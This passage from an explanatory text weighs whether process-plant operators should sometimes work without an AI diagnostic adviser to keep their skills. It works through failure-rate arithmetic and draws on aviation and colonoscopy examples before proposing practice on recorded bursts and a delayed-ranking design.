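Simulator sessions are occasional, so some people argue that operators should also do part of their real work unaided. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety alert that encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand in training and in normal service, for example when workload is low. Unlike a drill, real work exercises the habit of following the plant through hours when nothing happens. The pilots Casner studied seem to have lost track partly because their minds wandered during such hours.

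The objection is that switching off a good aid makes the work less safe while it is off. With the rates used earlier for the allowed outage time, crews fail to stop the pressure rise in 5 per cent of bursts by hand and in 1 per cent with the adviser. Suppose the plant switches the adviser off for a tenth of all bursts:

added failures = 52 × 0.10 × (0.05 − 0.01) ≈ 0.21 a year

Suppose also that without this practice the failure rate by hand would rise to 20 per cent. The adviser is unavailable for 2 per cent of bursts, so the practice prevents:

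avoided failures = 52 × 0.02 × (0.20 − 0.05) ≈ 0.16 a year

On these figures, the practice does slightly more harm than good. But even an adviser that is working normally gets about three bursts a year wrong. If practised crews fail 5 percentage points less often in those bursts, they avoid another 0.15 failures a year, which makes the practice worthwhile. The answer depends on rates that hardly any plant has measured, so these figures don't settle the dispute.

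The colonoscopy study gives a reason to doubt that alternating is enough. Unaided detection fell even though the doctors still did almost half of their examinations without the AI. If the AI caused that fall, regular unaided work did not prevent it. Patients examined on the days without AI bore any resulting harm.

The process plant has easier ways to practise diagnosis. On a quiet shift, one operator can diagnose a recorded burst on a separate screen while the others run the plant. This takes about 20 minutes and puts nobody at risk. In a real burst, the adviser could withhold its ranking until an operator enters a likely cause or two minutes pass. The full delay would reduce the crew's margin from 13 minutes to 11, but every burst would give operators some practice.

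With these two measures and a simulator session every three months, the plant has little reason to switch the adviser off during a real burst. Having operators do real work without the aid is easier to justify when no simulator resembles the job closely enough. Managers should then choose the easiest cases, put a second person on duty and let the operator turn the aid back on at any time.
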